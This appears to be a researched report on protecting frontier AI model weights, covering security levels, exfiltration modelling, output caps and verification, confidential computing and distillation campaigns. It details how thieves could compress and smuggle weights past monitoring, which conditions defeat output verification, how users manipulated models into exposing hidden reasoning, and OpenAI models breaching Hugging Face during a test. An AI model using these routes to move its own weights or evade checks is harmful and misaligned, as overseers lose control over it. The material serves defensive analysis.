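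The largest change comes at **SL4**, which is meant to stop most ordinary operations by intelligence agencies. These agencies may know of many software flaws that nobody else does, so the company can no longer rely on software alone to enforce its most important rules. It needs specialised hardware, including the kind used for confidential computing. It also isolates the machines that store the weights, bans personal devices nearby, occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets investors. Security staff must have the authority to refuse requests from the rest of the company, even if that slows research.

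At **SL5** the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody is allowed near the weights unsupervised. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material get personal protection, and the company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. If an important system breaks, engineers can't connect an outside device to repair it. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

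The number of independent layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 9 percent at SL3, 0.8 percent at SL4 and less than 0.01 percent at SL5. But if all eight layers depend on the same administrator, an attacker may be able to defeat them together by bribing that person.

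### How reliable is the scale?

RAND's levels are a careful summary of expert opinion. RAND did not test them by building a system at each level and hiring people to attack it, so nobody knows how often an SL3 company would keep out an OC3 gang. Most experts scored fewer than half of the methods, and RAND combined numbers, ranges and general comments into what it calls a conceptual "center of mass". RAND also says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

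The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about basic questions at the levels above. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company that spends heavily on SL4 is therefore relying on the part of the framework the experts agreed on least.

RAND suspected that its scores were too low, because the public record omits secret attacks and methods that outsiders haven't discovered. The scores are also more than two years old. In 2024 RAND called confidential computing promising but not yet ready for production, and no public model could attack operating systems the way Claude Mythos Preview now can. The scale is still useful for comparing companies and asking specific questions about their defences, but it can't give a reliable probability that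 a particular model is safe.

### A first standard for SL5

RAND set out the goal of SL5 but didn't fully explain how to achieve it. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to work out how, with participants from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and government. The group wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 within months of deciding they need it, but doesn't ask them to adopt it now.

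In March 2026 the group published a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). They want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and possible to activate within six months. The web version has 43 controls in ten families, including access control, physical protection, personnel security and supply chains. The families come from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The draft mostly adds instructions to controls that high-security organisations already know.

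The authors began with whatever takes longest to prepare:

- **Buildings.** Rooms connected to the protected network need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, usually no windows, and shielding against radio signals that could reveal what a computer is doing. Builders need to include much of this from the start.
- **Hardware.** The draft calls for AI chips that can protect a model even if an intruder controls the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor for this, and commercial protections generally don't cover physical attacks on the chip. New features take years to develop, so AI companies have to influence the chipmakers' plans early.
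- **Staff.** The draft has five grades of trust, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each grade. Only people at the top grade may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and always at least two together. A company can't recruit and vet enough of them in the week after a threat appears.

The design has an outer network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the systems that use the weights directly sit in smaller "weight enclaves". Researchers can try out new code on the outer network, but the enclaves run only code that the company has tested and signed.

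Keeping a model off the internet would not suit a chatbot, which has to answer questions from the internet. The proposal is mainly meant for an AI company close to automating its own research. The argument is that such a company will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and so will have less reason to connect the model to the internet. This is plausible for an unreleased research model. It helps less if the company also wants to sell that model, because it then needs copies on machines that customers can reach.

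Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or detect training data that an enemy has designed to corrupt a model. Each enclave must fit in a single building, which may make it impossible to train a model across several sites in the usual way. The draft thanks security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions but states that these don't imply endorsement, and contributing doesn't commit either company to meeting SL5.

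### What the companies promise, and where they stand

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code, so they have promised to withstand insiders and criminals of roughly OC3 strength. Meta has not signed it.

| Company | Criminals and insiders | Intelligence services |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI | Promised under the Code | Only if the company expects them |
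| Meta | No promise under the Code | No promise under the Code |

In a risk report from August, Anthropic called two groups of attackers "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown flaws (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard.

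Outside estimates are similar. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, Faisal writes, citing two people familiar with the matter. Mehta's account of the same article, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), puts both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, also said neither was fully at SL3.

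Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since outsiders can miss good defences as well as bad ones. Reuters also could not verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic's own admission is better evidence, because the company had little to gain from making it. But the admission concerns states and the most skilled insiders, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached SL3.

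Whether both companies meet SL3 matters because they promised roughly that level of security in the Code. If they are below it, criminals or ordinary insiders might be able to steal the weights, and the AI Office would have reason to ask whether the companies are keeping their commitment. Being below SL3 would not by itself show that they had broken it, since the Code's measures are not the same as RAND's.

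### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted one and arguably two leading models as "irreversibly leaked", but these were LLaMA and Miqu, which look like unauthorised releases rather than thefts.

No confirmed theft of weights seems to have become public since then. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 never had its weights. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies allegedly trained their own models on the American models' answers, which does not require the weights.

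The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A company still has its weights after someone copies them, so it may not notice the theft. RAND notes that most skilled, persistent intruders stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A company that discovers a theft may also choose not to disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) recounts that OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, which learned of the breach from the New York Times the following year. The hacker is not believed to have reached the company's algorithms or training data, but if weights had been stolen,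 the public might have learned of it just as late.

The lack of public reports that a state has stolen a frontier model is only weak evidence that none has. If someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that such a theft has happened, and a 20 percent chance that it would have become public by now if it had, the lack of reports should lower the first figure only to roughly 26 percent. It is better evidence against theft by people who want to publish the weights or sell them widely, because others would probably notice the copies, as they did with LLaMA.

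### When attackers have AI

RAND measured attackers mainly by their people, time and money. AI models make those resources a weaker guide to what an attacker can do. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that they found an undocumented flaw and used it to break in, at a pace a human team without AI would be unlikely to match.

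RAND marked seven of its 38 methods as likely to change very rapidly, including deceiving staff and cracking passwords, but not the discovery of unknown software flaws, where AI has since made some of its most striking progress. RAND gave a lone professional with $10,000 no more than a 20 percent chance of having a large supply of such flaws, and gave intelligence agencies 60 percent or more. With a model like Mythos Preview, the lone professional might do as well as RAND expected an agency to. The professional would first have to get the model, which is one reason stealing one could make the next theft easier.

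AI does much less to help a criminal plant an agent, intercept phone calls or walk past a guard. A criminal using AI might be at OC4 for breaking into software and at OC2 for nearly everything else, which doesn't fit a scale where each class is stronger than the last in every way. A company that only wants to keep out criminals may therefore need some defences that RAND reserved for keeping out states, such as isolated storage and extra layers of security, though it probably still doesn't need to vet its investors.

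Defenders have the same tools as attackers, and sometimes get them first, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme, so OpenAI could learn from it. Staying ahead depends largely on how fast defenders install patches, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

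An intelligence service that fears what a model can do has a reason to want its own copy. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen presented the models as a danger to China but did not accuse anyone of using them against it.

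## Getting weights out of a data centre, and stopping it

A hacker who breaks into the machine that holds a model's weights still has to get the file out of the data centre. An insider might carry it out on a drive, but an intruder who came in over the network usually has to send it out over the network too, past the provider's monitoring.

The size of the weights file helps the defender, because a chatbot's normal traffic is tiny by comparison. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 67 million users would receive 2 terabytes a day, the size of one large model. The traffic is also predictable, since a server that only answers customers should send nothing but answers.

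How much this helps depends on the speed of the theft. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish three cases. A very fast theft is over before anyone can react, while one that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to interrupt it. If the theft takes many months, the stolen model may be out of date by the time the thief has it, though it can still be dangerous.

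### How long a theft takes

Brown and colleagues model a thief who already controls the server and has to hide the weights in ordinary-looking traffic. Two formulas give the result:

days needed = size of the file sent ÷ data smuggled out per day

chance of success = (1 − p)^days

Here p is the chance that the defender notices the theft on any given day. The thief fails if the defender notices before the last piece of the weights has left the data centre.

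In the paper, the first formula has a separate term for compression. Brown and colleagues define this term as the reduction in size but multiply it by the size of the model, so entering 16 for a 16-fold compression makes the calculated file 16 times larger. The formula works only with a fraction such as 1/16, and they enter 1/32 in their own estimates.

Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the thief can smuggle out 20 gigabytes a day. The table shows the chance of success for three values of p.

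| Situation | File sent | Smuggled per day | Days | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 2 TB | 20 GB | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 16-fold compression | 125 GB | 20 GB | about 6 | 99% | 94% | 73% |
| 16-fold compression and a stricter limit | 125 GB | 1.25 GB | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |

A limit of 1.25 gigabytes a day cancels out the compression exactly. But slowing the theft only helps if the defender is looking for it. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1 percent, a thief who needs 100 days still succeeds about nine times in ten.

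The weakest assumption is that p stays the same however much the thief sends, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge. If the monitoring reacts only to the amount of data, slowing the thief down doesn't help the defender, because the same number of gigabytes still has to get past it. Compression would still help the thief. Real defenders look for signs of the intruder as well as large transfers, so a limit probably helps, but less than the table suggests. The model also leaves out the chance that someone notices the computing power used on the server to compress the weights, which favours the defender.

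For their own estimates, the researchers assume that a model like GPT-4 is 3.6 terabytes and that p is 0.1 percent. With their most pessimistic inputs, stealing the weights through a service that sends only text would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also generates one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it, because one image contains about 50 times as much data as ten pages of text. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest that providers keep the language model on different machines from those that send out images, voice and video, and limit what passes between them.

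### How far can a thief shrink the file?

Providers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed version to work well and answer quickly. A thief can instead accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the file could be if the thief did this. They used two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and measured the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

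| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The main result is that the smaller model, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, scored only 1.6 points below the original. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair used 1 billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in the model's original training. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same extra training, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

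The larger model did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 after an 11-fold reduction, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Brown and colleagues make a more favourable comparison, with an existing compression method called AQLM, which scored only 34.0 at 1.5 bits per weight. They repaired the larger model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller one. More training might have recovered some of the loss, but they did not show that it would.

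Their summary also mentions compression of up to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs". This rests on an extrapolation to Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, which they think a thief might be able to shrink 160-fold. They measured only how far that model's compressed weights differed from the originals, and did not fully evaluate what the compressed model could still do. The difference was small, but individual weights tend to be smaller in larger models, so even a small error may matter a great deal.

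A defender could reasonably plan for 14-fold compression and treat 100-fold as unproven. Models that providers already store at low precision have less room to shrink. Kimi K3, at roughly 4 bits per weight, would become only about 3.5 times smaller at 1.15 bits. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is also a poor guide to the skills that make a frontier model worth stealing. A compressed copy that still passes it may be much worse than the original at finding flaws in an operating system.

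### Limits on outgoing data

The simplest defence is to cap how much data can leave the data centre over the network. If the cap is 10 gigabytes, a thief can't get more out by hiding the data. Rinberg and colleagues say Anthropic uses such limits.

In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware to enforce the cap around each weight enclave, the small isolated network where a model runs. An intruder who takes over the software then can't raise the cap, and it works even if nobody notices the attempt. It should work equally well against a model trying to move its own weights. Larger transfers between enclaves have to be made on encrypted drives under guard.

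The cap works only if the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say a company needs other controls where this isn't true. They also suggest ways to send less. The enclave can remove the model's written reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many results into one. The protected model could also write only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the details to weaker models outside.

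The cap also has to cover every way the weights could leave. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Each server might stay under its own limit, so the provider needs a limit on the total. The cap would also miss weights copied from a forgotten backup in another building or carried out on a drive in someone's bag.

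A total limit can leave too little capacity for customers. At 2 kilobytes per answer, 1.25 gigabytes a day allows only 625,000 answers, far too few for a popular chatbot. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) suggest compressing the answers, since text compresses much more easily than weights. When they had a model shorten its answer and then compressed the result, it was about 3 percent of the original size. The same limit could then allow something like 20 million answers a day, which a machine outside the limited connection would decompress.

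They also tested a more extreme design, in which the strong model sends only "yes" or "no". A weaker model outside the protected area drafts an answer, asks the strong model ten questions about it and revises it. Claude Haiku asked the questions and the stronger Claude Opus answered them. On problems that Haiku had got wrong but a stronger model could solve, this method corrected 23 to 72 percent of the answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

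Those numbers overstate how well the method works. Haiku often improved nearly as much when it answered its own questions. On one set of school maths problems, it corrected 19 percent of its mistakes alone and 23 percent with help from Opus. Opus also had the correct solution when it replied, which it would not have with a real customer. The researchers tested maths, science and code, and don't know how well the method would work for advice or creative writing.

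### Checking that the answers are genuine

A cap limits all traffic, including legitimate answers. Output verification aims to reduce the share of that traffic in which a thief can hide data. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Rerunning the model with the same question and seed should produce nearly all the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, so the answer will no longer match the rerun.

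The match is never perfect, because small rounding differences between runs occasionally change a token, and a thief can hide data only in these mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. The model always chose the same next token at about 95 percent of positions in its answers. A smaller model on the researchers' own equipment did so at 99.8 percent of positions.

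In the proposed system, the provider logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate verification server rechecks a random sample. The server calculates how likely an honest run was to produce each token, allowing for rounding, and flags the unlikely ones. Rechecking an answer takes less computing time than writing it because the model can process the finished text all at once. The sample can be small. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, checking 460 answers gives a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does.

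The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 real user prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, they calculated that a thief avoiding detection would be limited to less than 0.5 percent of the information in the answers. That would slow a theft more than 200-fold, so a two-day theft would take over a year.

They give two inconsistent false-alarm rates: below 10⁻² (1 percent) in one place, and 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower, in another. For every million honest tokens, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would produce 100. A security team could perhaps investigate 100 false alarms, but it would soon start ignoring 10,000.

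The guarantee fails if the intruder can do any of the following:

- take over the verification server as well as the server that writes the answers;
- send an answer without logging it, or change the log afterwards;
- predict which answers the server will check, and hide data only in the others;
- influence the seeds, and so hide data in the choice of random numbers;
- use a side channel, such as the timing of the answers instead of their content.

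The verification server is easier to protect than the one that answers customers. It can run slowly, on separate equipment with almost no outside connection, and a different team can look after it. But checking a sample of answers only detects theft. To prevent it, the provider would have to hold back answers until they pass the check, or act quickly on alarms.

Verification works best together with a cap on outgoing data. If the 0.5 percent figure held for a real service, a provider could send out 250 gigabytes a day and a thief could use only 1.25 gigabytes of it to smuggle out weights. The full 250 gigabytes is enough for 125 million uncompressed answers of 2 kilobytes each.

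### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. The first, extra training intended to make the weights harder to compress, increased the size of the compressed file by 3 to 10 percent. In the example above, that would extend the theft from about six days to just under seven at best, and lower the thief's chance of success from 94 to 93 percent.

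The second was to keep changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. This works only if the thief can't work out how the pieces correspond. The researchers found a mathematical way to line them up, which needed little computing when tested on one layer of a small model. Recovering a whole model at once proved much harder, but they still concluded that the defence is not enough on its own.

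They were most positive about the third, a watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. This could show investigators which data centre the thief got into, whereas other watermarks can trace a disloyal recipient. Adding this watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second. The researchers could still read the whole mark without errors after training the model further on 1.2 million tokens.

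A watermark works only if the thief fails to remove it, and Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal. They also retrained the watermarked model on far fewer tokens than the 1 billion they needed to repair the small compressed model, so the mark might not survive the kind of theft they warn about. Even a permanent mark is useful only if the provider sees the stolen copy, and an intelligence service would keep its copy to itself.

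### Protecting the weights in memory

The defences described so far assume that an intruder can already read the weights. It would be better to prevent that, but the weights have to be in a chip's memory for the model to run, and when the chips belong to a cloud company, other people may have access to the building, the cables or neighbouring machines.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how someone who copies the raw memory can rebuild a model, because common software places the weights there in long, orderly blocks. The researchers' program scatters the blocks and can rearrange them while the model is running. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours without the program, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time when it was in use.

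The protection did not measurably slow the models' answers, although loading a model took about a second longer per gigabyte. The tests were fairly small, with models of 8 to 30 billion weights, and the researchers simulated one of the two attacks instead of tapping a real cable. Eight hours is also a short time for an intelligence service. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft more expensive and don't expect to make it impossible.

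CloakLM works only if the machine's operating system and firmware are secure. An intruder who controls them, or who can read the record of where each block went, can put the weights back in order. It therefore protects against a dishonest neighbour in the data centre, but not against the thief Brown and colleagues describe, who has taken over the server.

Confidential computing goes further by using hardware to separate the model from the rest of the machine. Before the chip receives the key to the weights, it has to prove cryptographically that it is running approved code. Even the cloud company's administrators should then be unable to read the weights. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 percent.

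This protection still has gaps. Current Nvidia chips control access to their main memory but don't encrypt its contents, so someone who can physically tamper with the chip may be able to read the weights. Every machine that handles the model also has to support the protection, because the weights are unprotected on any machine that doesn't. Thiergart and colleagues add that current systems can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to send data out.

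Confidential computing also assumes that the approved code is trustworthy. If an attacker adds malicious code to an update and the provider signs it, the hardware will release the weights to that code. The model's answers also have to leave the protected area, so the provider still needs to limit and check them.

According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the servers that handle customers' requests. They describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. For example, companies lack a common way to verify chips from different makers, and they lack tools that can monitor a system without looking inside it. Most of this work also leaves out training. The experts they consulted ranked a more ambitious idea, a tamper-resistant hardware module designed to hold model weights, eighth in importance.

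## Taking a model's abilities or methods without its weights

A rival can gain much of what makes a model valuable without obtaining its weights. It can learn from the model's answers, which the provider sends out on purpose, or from a newly hired engineer who explains how her former team trained the model. Sealing the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware would not prevent either.

### How distillation works

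Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer writes many prompts, collects the teacher's answers, and trains the student until it tends to answer the same way. The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), rivals have used Claude to grade answers and generate training tasks for their own models.

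Good examples save the student from finding a method by trial and error. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it reported using R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and training a smaller Alibaba model, with 32 billion weights, on them. Nobody objected, because DeepSeek owned the teacher. The student solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult American maths exam, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The same Alibaba model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

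The student had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Distillation mostly taught it to make better use of what it knew, and is much less effective at passing on knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but tests showed that the students had picked up ChatGPT's confident style and little of its factual accuracy. Brown and colleagues write that students typically perform significantly worse than their teachers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI companies, writes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student's performance also depends on how many answers its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has for training. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need a good student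 model or a training run.

The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic both warn that a student model may acquire dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, since the student's developer can discard every refusal before training. But the developer can also add its own safeguards, and a teacher that refuses to explain how to make a weapon provides no examples of how to do it.

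### Recovering actual weights from answers

Extraction is a different attack, in which someone works out a model's parameters from its answers. Brown and colleagues mention research from 2016 that recovered every weight of a very simple classifier this way. Language models are far too large and complicated to extract in full, but an attacker can extract part of one.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries. The recovered layers differed from the originals by a mathematical transformation that they could not determine. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack.

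The final layer holds only a small share of a large model's weights. In a model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and a final layer that takes in 7,000 numbers at a time, that layer holds about 1.1 billion, or 0.1 percent. The attack revealed something about the models' design, but not enough to run a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Companies now worry much more about distillation, because it produces a working model without recovering any of the teacher's weights.

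### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic published the most detailed account on 23 February. It accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and working through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

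Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with other customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It describes this evidence but doesn't publish it, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

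In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made their own accusation in a joint advisory, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that these companies have allegedly taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to Caixin Global (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

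Two days later Anthropic published a longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Only one case in it, a distillation case, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. According to ClawBeat's summary, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic now accused seven companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. Some of the accused had used stolen credit cards and API keys. Others had silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, or bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers.

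The Chinese embassy had already called a similar White House memo "pure slander" in April, according to PC Gamer. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in a *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025. Its researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model included many answers from OpenAI models, so that model may have learned from them indirectly.

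### The fight over reasoning traces

Before answering a hard question, a model writes out its working, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The trace includes false starts and corrections, so a student model can learn from it how to solve a problem, whereas the answer alone shows only the result. When OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, those given exact traces did better than those given only summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

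Providers therefore tend to hide the full trace and show customers a summary. In July 2026 OpenAI found users trying to get the hidden version. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by the time OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the users manipulated the models into repeating the protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

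OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the accounts to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, telling Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment but had not received a reply when the story appeared.

OpenAI added protections in August, but they left a gap. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October the security firm Xint revealed it had used other OpenAI models to help recover one OpenAI model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw could have allowed large-scale distillation, but it didn't report training a model on the recovered reasoning, so how much a rival would have gained is unknown.

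### How much does distillation explain?

Anthropic says the rapid progress of these Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. This claim is much stronger than the claim that they sent millions of prompts, and the evidence for it is much weaker. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how large a role distillation plays in China's AI sector.

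The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 7 trillion that Alibaba used to train its older Qwen2 models. But the R1 experiment shows that fewer than a million well-chosen examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning. Only DeepSeek knows what it did with its 150,000 exchanges, which could have been valuable or just a minor experiment.

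Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. This gap doesn't settle the question either, because companies would trail whether they learned from American models' answers or read American research papers and had fewer chips.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It supports US export controls on advanced chips and argues that people wrongly take the Chinese companies' success as proof that the controls have failed. That argument is stronger if distillation explains the success. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also treats distillation as one of the ways Chinese developers make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic's interest does not make its claim false. Testing the claim would require training the same student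 model with and without the American models' answers and comparing the results, and only the Chinese companies have the data to do that.

Some evidence also comes from outside the American companies. *Stolen Thoughts*, a paper that described an earlier way to expose hidden reasoning, suggested that some open-weight models might have been distilled from other models. The Stack names Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among those implicated. Several Chinese companies most likely distilled American models on a large scale. This probably helped them, but nobody outside those companies can estimate well how much.

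### What the defences cost honest users

The simplest defence would be a limit on how much each account can ask. It fails because the distillers spread their prompts so thinly.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | about 1,150, or 26 a day |
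| Accounts that OpenAI detected, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

A programmer could send Claude 26 requests in a morning, so the provider has to look for what the accounts have in common, such as shared payment methods, identical timing, or thousands of variations on one prompt. According to AFCEA, an American defence and technology association, the September advisory suggests watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. The advisory also urges AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share what they find, since a distiller banned from one service may move to another.

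Even an accurate detector will flag many honest customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. If the detector catches 95 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else, it will flag about 24,000 accounts that belong to distillers and 50,000 that don't. The provider can't simply ban them all, so it has to have a person review the accounts or ask their owners to prove who they are.

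Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts. Distillers often abused programmes for students, start-ups and security researchers, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on those groups. However, they are also the customers least likely to have company paperwork. A reseller with enough money can still get around the checks by paying real people to open accounts.

CISA also recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on them learns less. This is the most troubling of the defences, because a customer who gets worse answers by mistake may never find out, whereas one who is banned by mistake can appeal. A hospital's software team that was wrongly flagged, for example, could be working from degraded advice. Providers should use this measure only on accounts they have already investigated, and even then it would often be better to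 close the accounts.

Hiding reasoning traces affects all users, including those who aren't trying to copy the model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes several overlapping protections for these traces. The API now discards a model's earlier reasoning if a customer edits the messages that came before it, and a filter looks for reasoning that the model might pass to an outside tool. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These results cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, and Xint's discovery shows how a new attack can get around a fix.

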